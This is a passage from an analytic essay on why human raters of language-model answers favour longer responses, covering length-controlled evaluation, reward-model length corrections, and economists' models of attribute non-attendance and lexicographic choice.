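Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, warn that a cue such as length may predict preferences at first but stop predicting them once model builders optimise for it. They also show that a one-line instruction is enough to change the length of every response. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model, rather than a person, compares each response with one from a baseline model. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against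 its own ordinary responses. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Human raters might react less strongly.

A rater compares two answers to the same question, so the high failure rate of longer responses in the medical data doesn't by itself make length a bad cue. Elhassan and colleagues found that failures rose sharply when the case description was long, and the longer of two answers to the same hard case could still be the better one.

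### Raters who can check

Raters may choose long answers because they value detail, or because they can't judge correctness and use length instead. Comparing experts with other raters should help to separate these reasons, since the length effect should shrink among experts if it comes from difficulty judging correctness, but not necessarily if raters value detail.

The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data nearly always chose the response they had rated more accurate, as one would expect of people who can check accuracy. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Lawyers preferred the better response 66.9% of the time. But the better response was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so this result alone can't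 show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent response and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent response by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The excellent responses' win rate on these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

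To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, they assumed that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it. With *Q* for the other differences and *L* for length, in percentage points:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 before, and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7 after.

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent responses' advantage over chance. The estimate of the remaining 34% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 57%.

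That is a large length effect for lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, and it counts against the idea that raters rely on length only when they lack expertise. But the lawyers may have wanted more analysis, which the longer rewrites could have contained. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate a length bias from a real difference in substance.

Although the lawyers were able to check the responses, many of them probably skimmed. The median comparison in the original study took 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, the two responses differed in length by about 595 words or more, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An expert who skims has some of the same reasons to rely on length as a layperson.

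### Very long answers

Raters who value detail should gain less from each addition as answers grow, and at some point the extra detail should not be worth the extra reading. Raters who use length as a cue for quality should also stop favouring longer answers once extreme length suggests rambling. Neither account fits a model in which each extra word always adds the same amount to the score.

Human raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual responses, were more likely to choose the longer response as the gap in length grew, but the preference weakened when the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of the longest responses contained gibberish, because models at the time wrote poorly in many languages. If so, raters noticed the gibberish and didn't simply reward length. The study capped responses at 300 words, so it can't show how raters judge much longer ones.

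Yang and colleagues' legal responses go much further:

| Gap in length (words) | Better response preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

They found no statistical evidence that a bigger gap made lawyers more likely to choose the better response, which was almost always the longer one. If a 200-word lead gave a response a 64% chance of winning and every word counted equally, a 1,000-word lead would give it a 95% chance. The actual chance barely changed as the lead grew. Lawyers seem to have responded to which response was longer and much less to how much longer it was. This fits slightly better with length being a rough sign of quality than with lawyers valuing each additional piece of analysis, but the results would look much the same if lawyers valued detail and soon had enough.

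### What length correction removes

Developers and leaderboards often remove the effect of length from their scores, as Arena does with style control. Dubois and colleagues do something similar for AlpacaEval by estimating how much length contributes to each win and then predicting the win rate for responses of equal length. They call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that a model affects the length of its responses, length affects the verdict, and this indirect effect should not count.

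If raters want detail, responses should get credit for it. In the earlier hypothetical model, each extra 100 words has a weight of 0.5. Suppose 0.3 of this reflects detail that raters value and 0.2 reflects an outdated belief that long answers are more accurate. A response that is 200 words longer should then lead by 0.6 in log-odds, which gives it a 65% chance of winning against an otherwise equal response. Correcting fully for length removes the whole weight and reduces that chance to 50%.

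Dubois and colleagues' correction brought AlpacaEval closer to human judgement, raising the rank correlation between its results and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. However, they corrected a language model's judgements and left any effect of length on Arena's human votes in place. The improvement suggests that the automated judge gave length more weight than people do, but it doesn't show that people give it too much.

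Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* against correcting for length the same way for every prompt. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and tried two existing corrections. One balances the training data so that chosen responses are not longer on average than rejected ones. The other, Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. They also built an adaptive model that adjusts the weight given to length according to the prompt.

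| Reward model | Agrees with raters | Errors where raters chose the longer response | Errors where they chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and conclude that the standard corrections fail where length legitimately matters. But they sorted the pairs by whether the longer response had won, so any model that stops favouring length will make more errors in that group, whatever the raters' reasons. The drop in overall agreement is also inconclusive, because agreement is measured against the raters' own choices. If the raters were biased, a correction that removed the bias would also lower agreement.

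The adaptive model's scores had almost no overall correlation with length, yet it agreed with raters slightly more often than the uncorrected model did. That suggests that people want length for some prompts and not for others. But when Bu and colleagues started from two other language models, the uncorrected version agreed with raters slightly more often.

Whether to correct for length also depends on why raters favour it. A rater who uses length only as a sign of correctness would ignore it if they knew which answer was correct. In that case the length effect is a bias in the sense used here, even though the rater is reasoning well with limited information, and a developer who can check correctness independently should reward correctness instead of length. But a rater who likes detail would still choose the longer answer even when fully informed.

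To account for this difference, *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes only that length should not change a reward model's score when correctness is fixed, so that a wordy wrong answer can't outscore a short right one. School maths problems can be used to test this, because a solution can be shortened or padded without changing the answer. On such problems, some leading reward models had overcorrected and penalised wordy solutions. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes a related training method that uses some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content.

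These methods still produce one score for everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. People disagree about how much detail they want, so a single weight on length, corrected or not, will be wrong for many of them.

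## The view that raters ignore some attributes

Raters may ignore some attributes of a response instead of weighing them all. Economists call this attribute non-attendance. A rater who doesn't notice a factual error, or doesn't care about it, chooses as if it weren't there. On this view, a long, wrong answer can win votes even if no rater decided that the extra length made up for the mistake.

Economists came across the problem when they used choice surveys to estimate how much people would pay for a shorter journey or a restored wetland. They calculate that amount by dividing the weight on the journey or the wetland by the weight on money. If some respondents ignored the price, the estimated weight on money is too small, and the estimate of what people would pay is usually too large.

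### Origins in transport and environmental economics

In *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, Lew and Whitehead trace the idea that people ignore some attributes to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on bounded rationality. Simon argued that people choose sensibly within limits on their time, attention and ability to calculate. Building on this, some economists assume that people try to take in all the information and make more mistakes when there is more of it. Others think that people stop taking in information once a better choice is no longer worth the effort, so they may ignore some attributes altogether.

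The first studies devoted to non-attendance appeared in 2005. One of them, *The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (Hensher, Rose and Greene), analysed a survey of car commuters in Sydney. The details are in *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies* (Hensher, 2004), which seems to be an early draft of the paper. Interviewers asked 502 commuters to choose between trips that differed in travel time, cost and how uncertain the travel time was, then asked which attributes they had ignored. In the simplest version of the survey, with only three attributes, 39% had ignored the total cost and 42% the uncertainty.

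Hensher first estimated the weights in the usual way, then again with a weight of zero on any attribute a commuter said they had ignored. The estimated value of saving an hour in free-flowing traffic fell from $11.18 to $9.39. The weight on time hardly changed, but the weight on running costs grew by 19% because the average no longer included people whom those costs did not influence. For other kinds of travel time, such as time in stop-start traffic, the usual method overestimated the value by 6% to 44%.

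This approach relies on people knowing what they ignored and reporting it accurately. Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation*, instead inferred non-attendance from the choices themselves, using a survey about landscapes in Ireland. They found that people tended to ignore two attributes, one of which was probably cost. According to Hensher (2012), in *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making*, more than 90% of the sample ignored cost, which was the amount they would personally pay each year through their taxes. (More recently, some researchers have tracked respondents' eye movements as well.)

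### Why people ignore attributes

Raters may ignore an attribute simply because it doesn't matter to them. Hensher gives the example of the paint under a car's carpets. Under a compensatory rule with a positive weight on paint colour, a striking enough colour could make up for poor fuel economy, which is absurd for a buyer who will never see the paint.

Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, asked people why they had ignored attributes. Some gave this reason. Others wanted to simplify the choice, though their choices suggested that they had not ignored the attribute completely. Still others had what Alemu and colleagues call protest-like reasons. For instance, someone may ignore the size of a new tax because they object to it on principle or doubt that the government would ever collect it.

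People also seem to ignore attributes more often when they take more effort to evaluate. Hensher describes an experiment with 16 versions of a survey in which respondents reported ignoring more attributes when the values were close together. He suggests that small differences are harder to evaluate than large ones. Respondents also ignored more attributes when each attribute could take more values.

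Raters of language models could ignore an attribute for several reasons. A person who asks for a limerick about Napoleon may not care whether the dates are right. An annotator with many comparisons left to do may not look up a date, and one who disagrees with the instructions may not apply them. A user who has seen chatbots invent sources may ignore all citations.

The reason people ignore an attribute affects what an analyst should conclude. Hensher describes a study of Australian drivers choosing between toll roads and free ones, in which 28.9% of the sample fell into groups that did not trade time against cost. If saving time is worth nothing to these drivers, the average value of an hour is $12.77. If they do value their time and the survey failed to show it, the best estimate is the average for everyone else, $17.96. Hensher doubts that so many drivers place no value on their time.

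Hole, Norman and Viney (2015), in *Response patterns in health state valuation using endogenous attribute attendance*, met the same problem when they estimated how people value different states of health. They could not tell from the choices alone whether non-attendance reflected a difference in preferences or a way of simplifying the task. Their conclusions were close to those of standard models under the first interpretation, but the estimated values changed under the second.

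### A class for every pattern of attention

The first of Scarpa and colleagues' two methods is now known as the equality-constrained latent class model. Like any latent class model, it assumes that each person belongs to one of several unobserved groups. Here the groups differ only in which attributes they ignore. Each class *q* has a list of ones and zeros, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, with a one for every attribute that its members attend to and a zero for every attribute that they ignore. For a member of that class,

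log-odds of choosing A = *m*₁*w*₁Δ₁ + *m*₂*w*₂Δ₂ + … + *m*ₖ*w*ₖΔₖ.

As before, Δ is A's lead on an attribute and *w* is the attribute's weight. Under the equality constraint, every class that attends to an attribute must give it the same weight, so the weights have no class label.

A rater can attend to or ignore each of the *k* attributes, so there are up to 2ᵏ classes. The table shows the four classes for the two attributes in the running example, where a correct answer is compared with a wrong one that is 200 words longer. Correctness has a weight of 1.5, and each extra 100 words has a weight of 0.5.

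| Rater attends to | Weight on correctness | Weight per 100 words | Chance of choosing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and length | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Correctness only | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Length only | 0 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Nobody observes which class a person belongs to, so the model has to work it out from several choices by the same person. Suppose a rater has made *T* choices. Let *P*_q(*t*) be the probability that a member of class *q* would make the choice this rater made in comparison *t*, and let *π*_q be the share of people in class *q*. The likelihood of the rater's whole record is then

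*L* = Σ_q *π*_q × *P*_q(1) × *P*_q(2) × … × *P*_q(*T*).

For each class, the model multiplies the probabilities of all the rater's choices. It then averages these products across classes, weighted by class share, to get the rater's likelihood. The analyst chooses the attribute weights and class shares that maximize the product of the likelihoods over all raters. Because each class's product covers all of a rater's choices, the model treats a rater who ignores correctness in one choice as ignoring it in every choice.

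The number of classes doubles with each added attribute, which soon becomes a problem. Five attributes give 32 classes. The twelve attributes that Movva and colleagues compared across preference datasets would give 4,096, most of which would contain almost no raters.

### A separate probability for each attribute

The model in Hole (2011), *A discrete choice model with endogenous attribute attendance*, keeps every class without estimating each share separately. It has one probability of attendance for each attribute and multiplies these probabilities to get the class shares. If 60% of raters attend to correctness and 90% attend to length, then 54% attend to both, 6% to correctness only, 36% to length only and 4% to neither.

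With five attributes, this takes five probabilities. The latent class model needs 31 shares, since all 32 must sum to one. With twelve attributes, the numbers are 12 and 4,095.

Hole's model has to assume that ignoring one attribute makes a person no more likely to ignore another. That is hard to believe for ratings. Suppose 60% of raters check the facts and 60% check whether the cited sources support them. The model implies that 36% do both, but if the same careful people do all the checking, the true figure is 60%.

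Hole applied the model to a survey in which 425 people chose between appointments with a family doctor. It fitted their choices much better than the standard model and estimated that only 30% of them had considered the cost. The estimate of what they would pay for a thorough examination fell from about £29 under the standard model to £16.

Such estimates can mislead when an attribute has little weight. In one result, the model estimated that everyone attended to whether the doctor was warm and friendly, yet the weight on that attribute was close to zero. *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen, 2013) explains that if an attribute's weight is zero, the share of people who attend to it can't be estimated, because attending to it and ignoring it lead to the same choices.

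Their own study shows that non-attendance doesn't always distort the results. They asked 571 Norwegian doctors to choose between two medicines for the same patient, 12 times each. The study found evidence that some doctors ignored attributes, including how effective the medicine was. But the doctors' estimated trade-offs between attributes were much the same whether or not the model allowed for this.

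### How common it is

The broadest figures come from an unpublished review of 32 articles by Petrolia and Hwang. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, report its main results:

| Share of respondents who | Average | Range across articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to every attribute | 47% | 6–100% |
| Ignore at least one attribute other than cost | 42% | 0–85% |
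| Ignore cost | 30% | 0–78% |

On average, more than half of respondents ignored at least one attribute, but the ranges are so wide that the averages are little help in predicting what will happen in a new setting. All 32 articles also focused on non-attendance, and researchers may be more likely to study it further and publish when they find it. The estimates also depend on the model. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, warn that conventional latent class models exaggerate non-attendance by counting people who care only a little about an attribute as ignoring it.

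Lagarde (2012), in *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, describes a survey about changes to clinical guidelines in which healthcare providers in Ghana chose between two hypothetical scenarios. Fewer than 3% considered every attribute, one of the lowest rates reported, and most considered only one or two. The providers were answering questions about their own work, so expertise does not guarantee that people will use all the information they are given.

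Allowing for non-attendance changed some of Lagarde's weights but not the predicted probabilities of each choice. Lagarde wanted to predict how providers would react to new guidelines, so this result was reassuring. It is less so for anyone studying why raters choose as they do, because a model's predictions can be accurate even when its explanation is wrong.

Most researchers do not test for non-attendance. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 choice experiments published in six leading journals of environmental and resource economics between 2021 and 2025. Forty-eight did not mention non-attendance, and only two made it a main part of the analysis. The regressions on raters' choices by Arena and by Movva and colleagues also do not include a class of raters who ignore an attribute.

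### What it does to the estimated weights

Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed two older surveys to show what researchers might be missing. Their model has only two classes of respondents, one that attends to every attribute and one that attends to none and so chooses at random.

In the first survey, 906 Florida residents voted on plans to restore the Sarasota Bay estuary, each with a one-off tax. About a quarter of them fell into the class that ignored every attribute. Setting these people aside raised the model's weights on wetlands, oyster beds and other environmental improvements by 20–28%, and its weight on the tax by 50%. The estimated amount that residents would pay for each improvement therefore fell by 15–20%.

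In the second, 485 anglers chose between charter boat trips, and 45% fell into the class that ignored every attribute. Compared with the standard model, the weight on the fee was 57% larger and the weight on having a captain with a known reputation was more than twice as large, while the weight on boat size was about the same. The estimate of what anglers would pay was 38% higher for a captain with a known reputation and 20% lower for a full-day trip.

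In both surveys most of the weights grew, as expected, because the standard model averages over people who respond to an attribute and people who do not, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The ratio of two weights can rise or fall, depending on which weight had been pulled down further. Hensher lists a survey about rural landscapes in which allowing for non-attendance nearly doubled the value of stone walls and cut the value of tidy farmyards by more than two-thirds.

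The two-class model is crude because a Sarasota resident who studied the plans but ignored the tax fits neither class, and that pattern may be common. Hindsley and colleagues cite a prairie restoration study by Li and Ando that allowed for every combination of ignoring or considering a project's cost and scale. The largest class, with 40% of respondents, ignored only the cost. Another 14% ignored only the scale, 11% ignored both, and about a third considered both. Hindsley and colleagues present their own model as a first step and do not claim it is the best.

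### If 40% of raters ignore correctness

The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose 60% of raters attend to both correctness and length, and the other 40% attend only to length. As in the table of classes, the attentive raters choose the correct answer 62% of the time and the others only 27%. Together,

P(correct answer wins) = (0.6 × 62%) + (0.4 × 27%) = 48%.

Most raters lean towards the correct answer, but the wrong answer wins slightly more often than not because the raters who ignore correctness have a stronger preference. They favour the long, wrong answer by 73 to 27, while the others favour the correct answer by only 62 to 38. With these weights, the wrong answer wins more often whenever more than about 35% of raters ignore correctness.

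Asking more people would make the majority vote less accurate. A single randomly chosen rater picks the correct answer 48% of the time, a majority of 101 raters about 35%, and a majority of 1,001 about 12%. Developers often collect several votes on a pair to cancel out individual mistakes, but that works only if the average rater is more likely to be right than wrong. A reward model that fitted these votes exactly would score the wrong answer 0.08 higher than the correct one.

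If the 40% who ignored the error wouldn't mind it even after someone pointed it out, the 48% rate of choosing the correct answer accurately reflects what this group wants. If they would mind but didn't check, the rate is biased 14 points too low, because a fully informed group would choose the correct answer 62% of the time.

An analyst who assumes that every rater attends to every attribute would get the wrong weights from these raters. When two answers are equally long, the 60% of raters who attend to correctness choose the correct one 82% of the time and the rest choose at random, so the correct answer wins 69% of the time. That implies a weight on correctness of about 0.8, compared with 1.5 for the raters who attend to it. The weight on length is still 0.5, because both groups respond to length equally. An error would therefore seem to offset 160 extra words, although it offsets 300 for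 the attentive raters and none for the others.

These incorrect weights still predict the votes quite well. They imply that the correct answer beats the longer, wrong one 45% of the time, close to the true 48%. As in Lagarde's study, an analyst who saw such good predictions would have little reason to suspect that any raters were ignoring an attribute.

Several choices by the same rater are more informative than one. If a rater picks the wrong answer in one such comparison, the chance that they belong to the 40% rises only to 56%. It rises to 80% if they pick the wrong answer in four out of five similar comparisons, and falls to 4% if they pick the correct answer in four out of five. This calculation assumes that the weights and group sizes are known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from the same choices. It also requires a record of who made each choice, which many preference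 datasets lack.

### Attributes that raters have to check

Choice surveys offer only indirect guidance about which attributes of a response raters ignore. The most useful finding is probably Hensher's, that people ignore more attributes when the values are hard to tell apart. Two response lengths are easy to tell apart, but a true sentence and a false one can look the same. If effort is the main reason for ignoring things, the attributes at the bottom of this table should suffer most:

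| Effort needed | Attributes |
|---|---|
| A glance | Length, headings, lists, emoji, number of citations |
| Reading the response | Tone, hedging, refusal, whether it addresses the request |
| Checking or expert knowledge | Correctness, whether sources support the claims, whether code works, missing warnings |

In Search Arena, even unsupported citations helped responses win votes, which fits this ordering. But users who treat citations as a rough sign of good research would vote the same way.

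Correctness isn't always hard to judge. A rater can tell without looking it up that an answer placing Paris in Italy is wrong, and a user who asks about their own job may already know the answer. Asking raters about accuracy also makes them more likely to consider it. Few of the clinicians who rated accuracy for Elhassan and colleagues can have ignored it, since they rarely chose the response they had rated less accurate.

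Length may also affect whether raters check an answer at all. A 600-word answer contains more claims than a 200-word one, so a rater needs more time to find a false claim. Adding words to a wrong answer could therefore raise its ratings both because raters favour longer answers and because fewer raters find the mistake.

### Where the comparison with survey tables is weak

"Ignoring" is a misleading word for raters who care about correctness, because they may not know which answer is correct. A survey respondent who ignores a fare, by contrast, could have read it in the table.

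A rater may spot one error and miss the next, which breaks the model's assumption that each rater stays in one class. Suppose all raters care about correctness, but each misses the error in 40% of comparisons and then judges by length. The correct answer again wins 48% of the time, even though no group of raters always ignores correctness.

In *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance*, Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff (2013) tested this difference with simulated respondents, so they knew exactly who had ignored which attributes. In some simulations, 20%, 40% or 60% of respondents ignored one attribute in every choice they made. A model that didn't account for this underestimated the weight on that attribute but estimated the other weights correctly. In other simulations, the same proportion of choices was affected, but those choices were scattered at random among respondents. The model then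 estimated all the weights incorrectly, including those on attributes that every respondent had considered.

It was also harder to detect that respondents ignored an attribute when they did so in only some of their choices. Mariel and colleagues tested a method, other than the latent class model, that infers ignored attributes from the choices. At its best settings, the method was right in 90% or more of cases when respondents were consistent, but in only about 80% when they were not. Raters who only sometimes check an attribute are probably more like the inconsistent respondents.

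The equality constraint is also doubtful. It assumes that raters who ignore correctness give length the same weight as other raters. But if longer answers are usually better, a rater who can't tell which answer is right has good reason to rely more on length. Suppose the 40% who don't check correctness give each extra 100 words a weight of 1 instead of 0.5. They then choose the correct answer only 12% of the time, and its overall share of choices falls from 48% to 42%.

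Raters can also seem to attend to an attribute they ignore when it is correlated with one they attend to. For example, if correct answers tend to be clearer and the analyst hasn't measured clarity, a rater who likes clear writing but never checks facts will seem to care about correctness.

Finally, much of the survey evidence concerns cost, and a response has no price. People may disregard a hypothetical tax because they know they will never pay it. Hindsley and colleagues cite work by Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli that interprets inattention to cost in roughly this way. This reason does not apply to a user who needs a correct answer to a real question, although it might apply to an annotator who will never use either response. The 47% average for full attendance is therefore a poor guide to how many raters attend to every attribute, and the 40% in the example is only an illustration.

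## The view that raters decide on one attribute and stop

A rater who looks only at length has no basis for choosing between two equally long answers. Another rater might also compare length first, but check which answer is correct when the lengths tie. This second rater follows a lexicographic rule, so called because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only if the first is the same.

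Both raters would pick a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. But if the answers were the same length, the second rater would pick the correct one.

### Priorities instead of weights

Δ₁ is A's lead on the most important attribute, Δ₂ is its lead on the next most important, and so on. A rater who follows a lexicographic rule chooses A if the first nonzero Δ is positive. No lead on a later attribute, however large, can make up for a deficit on an earlier one.

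Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, point out that this rigidity is unreasonable mainly when differences are tiny. For a rater who puts length first, one extra word would outweigh any number of errors. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had described a more plausible version, the lexicographic semiorder, in which small differences count as ties. With two attributes and a threshold *ε*, the rater

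- chooses the response that leads on attribute 1 if the lead is greater than *ε*
- otherwise chooses the response that leads on attribute 2.

Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are not fully reliable. The employer hires the higher-scoring of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one.

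The table compares three raters who choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. The first uses the weights from the running example (1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for each extra 100 words). The second uses the same weight for length but ignores correctness. The third considers length first, with a threshold of 100 words, and makes no random errors.

| Wrong answer is longer by | Weighs both: picks correct answer | Ignores correctness: picks correct answer | Length first: picks |
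|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 82% | 50% | Correct answer |
| 50 words | 78% | 44% | Correct answer |
| 200 words | 62% | 27% | Wrong answer |

A lexicographic rater who puts length first considers correctness only when two responses tie, or nearly tie, on length, so an analyst needs such pairs to distinguish this rater from one who ignores correctness. Goswami and colleagues note that choice experiments often leave this distinction unclear.

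Psychologists have studied a related rule called take-the-best, which people can use to judge facts. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger ranks the clues by how often each points to the right answer. They go down the list until a clue favours one city, then choose that city without considering the remaining clues.

A rater who can't check an answer could treat length as such a clue. In the earlier example, length was a better clue than the rater's own impression, so the rater considers it first and follows it if the two conflict, as they would under Bayes' rule. Stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy with only two independent clues, because the better one always outweighs the other, but it can with three. Suppose the rater's impression and one further clue are each right 65% of the time, and both favour the shorter answer. Together they favour it by 3.4 to 1, while length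 favours the longer answer by 2.25 to 1, but a rater using take-the-best still picks the longer answer.

### Reasons to stop early

The obvious reason for a rater to decide on one attribute and stop is to save effort. Reading two long responses can take several minutes, but a rater can see at a glance which is longer, so one who puts length first can settle most pairs without reading either response. Putting correctness first saves much less effort, because correctness usually takes the most work to check. A rater might still put it first because they believe a wrong answer is useless however well it is written.

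The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study nearly always chose the response they had rated more accurate, almost as if they put accuracy first. When they rated both responses equally accurate, their choice had to depend on something else.

Raters who put correctness first could thus produce a large length effect if they often see no difference in correctness. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called truthfulness a tie in 72% of comparisons. If they put truthfulness first, they decided those comparisons on other attributes. Length can't have been the only one, though. In the comparisons without a tie, they judged the longer response more truthful about 75% of the time. If they had gone by truthfulness first and length second, the longer response would therefore have won about 93% of all comparisons, but it won an average of 68% across the seven languages.

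### Always the cheapest, always the fastest

In choice surveys, researchers usually look for respondents who always choose the option that is best on one attribute. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, did this with four transport surveys. The simplest, a Danish survey, asked 2,197 people to make about eight choices each between two routes that differed only in time and cost. About 16% always took the cheaper route and 6% always took the faster one.

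Leaving out people who always took the cheaper route raised the estimated value of an hour's travel time by 48%, while leaving out those who always took the faster route lowered it by 25%.

The pattern is harder to interpret in the other surveys, which had more attributes. In one Australian survey, 41% of commuters and 48% of non-commuters always chose the lowest toll, but they may still have weighed other attributes when two routes had the same toll. The shares of non-commuters who always followed one of the five attributes add up to more than 100%, so some people's choices must have been consistent with following more than one. Some drivers may also have rejected toll roads as a protest.

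In *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006) surveyed 600 Irish adults about paying for improvements to the countryside. They then asked those who had chosen an improvement at least once which attributes they had considered. About a fifth named only one, most often rivers and lakes, and 64% named all five. When the researchers allowed for these answers, their estimate of the average amount people would pay each year for extensive work on rivers and lakes fell from €548 to €242.

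Campbell and colleagues call this lexicographic choice, but in the terms used here it is stated non-attendance. They did not ask what respondents would do if two options had equally clean rivers, and their model sets the weight to zero on any attribute a respondent did not consider. The study shows that many people say they relied on one attribute, but not that they would turn to a second one to break a tie.

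### How a rater who weighs everything can look the same

A person can always choose by one attribute without following a lexicographic rule. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, discuss three possible causes of such answers. People may really have lexicographic preferences, they may be simplifying a difficult task, or they may weigh every attribute but care so much about one that the survey's differences on the others are too small to change their choice. Sælensminde, whose work they cite, had also examined whether such answers reveal real lexicographic preferences.

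The last possibility follows directly from the weighted sum. Take a rater who weighs two attributes and makes no random errors. When the attributes favour different responses, the rater follows attribute 1 if

*w*₁|Δ₁| > *w*₂|Δ₂|.

The rater therefore follows attribute 1 in every pair, and looks lexicographic, if

*w*₁ / *w*₂ > the largest value of |Δ₂| / |Δ₁| in any pair where the attributes conflict.

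With more than two attributes, *w*₁|Δ₁| has to exceed the combined pull of everything on the other side, again in every pair.

This condition depends on the pairs as well as on the rater. In the running example, an error offsets 300 extra words. Suppose a rater with these weights makes no random mistakes and sees only pairs in which the wrong answer is longer than the correct one. If the gap is always less than 300 words, the rater always picks the correct answer and seems to put correctness first. If the gap is always more than 300 words, the same rater always picks the longer answer and seems to put length first.

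Hess and colleagues explain what an analyst can learn from such choices. If a rater picks the correct answer when the wrong one is 200 words longer, but picks the wrong one when it is 400 words longer, an error is worth between 200 and 400 words to that rater. If a rater picks the wrong answer at gaps of 400, 600 and 900 words, the analyst learns only that an error is worth less than 400 words to that rater, and possibly nothing.

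In three Norwegian travel surveys, between 21% and 41% of respondents followed a single attribute throughout a set of six or nine choices. Killi and colleagues looked for the cause. Most of the travel times and prices offered were within 25% of the respondent's usual trip, so someone with a short journey could save only a few minutes.

Several findings suggest that most of these people were making ordinary trade-offs:

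- Among car commuters, 77% of the lexicographic answers came from people who had earlier called the range of that attribute "very important". The figure was 42% for other answers.
- People with higher incomes were more likely always to choose the fastest trip, and public transport users with lower incomes were more likely always to choose the cheapest.
- Only 36% of the commuters who followed one attribute said that a single attribute had decided their choices. In a survey of Oslo residents it was 10%.
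- Few people said they had relied on one attribute to make the task easier.

Killi and colleagues conclude that people's choices followed one attribute mainly because of strong preferences and narrow ranges, but they can't rule out simplification. The difference matters because if people simplify, the analyst will overestimate how much they value the attribute they follow, but if the range is too narrow, the analyst may underestimate it.

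In *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, Van de Kaa (2017) tried to separate these explanations using data from 7,147 Dutch travellers, who each made 12 choices between trips that differed in time and cost. About 9% always took the fastest trip and 2% always took the cheapest. Van de Kaa reasoned that people who truly put time first disregard cost, so rich and poor people with the same amount of free time should be equally likely to take the fastest trip every time. If people trade time against money, richer people should be more likely to do so.

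The share who always took the fastest trip did rise with income, and the trend line reached roughly zero at zero income. The share was also higher in 1997 than in 1988, after inflation had reduced the real cost differences by about a fifth. People who ignore cost would not react to that. Van de Kaa concludes that true lexicographic choice was negligible. He also tested 16 rules for accepting or rejecting an option because an attribute passes a threshold. They explained only about 3% of responses that the main weighted-sum model could not.

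The income test is not conclusive, because rich people may be more likely to put time first. The rise between 1988 and 1997 is harder to explain that way, although other things may have changed in those nine years. Applying the result to raters is a bigger problem, because the Dutch travellers had only four numbers to compare in each choice and so had little reason to simplify. A rater comparing two long responses to a difficult question has much more reason to do so.

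### Too few choices per rater

Random variation also makes raters look lexicographic. A rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of picking it in all ten of ten pairs. The table gives the chance of picking the longer answer every time for raters who favor it more or less often, and for different numbers of pairs.

| Picks the longer answer | All of 5 pairs | All of 10 pairs | All of 20 pairs |
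|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% of the time | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% of the time | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If lexicographic raters are rare, even choosing the longer answer in ten out of ten pairs is weak evidence that a rater is lexicographic. Suppose 5% of raters always choose the longer answer and the other 95% choose it 80% of the time. Only about a third of the raters who choose it all ten times would be ones who always do.

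In the Norwegian surveys, fewer respondents kept to one attribute across more questions. In any set of nine choices, 17–22% of car commuters always chose the fastest trip. Only 8% did so in all three sets, although the range of travel times was narrower in the last set. Hess and colleagues warn that short surveys make apparent lexicographic behaviour more common.

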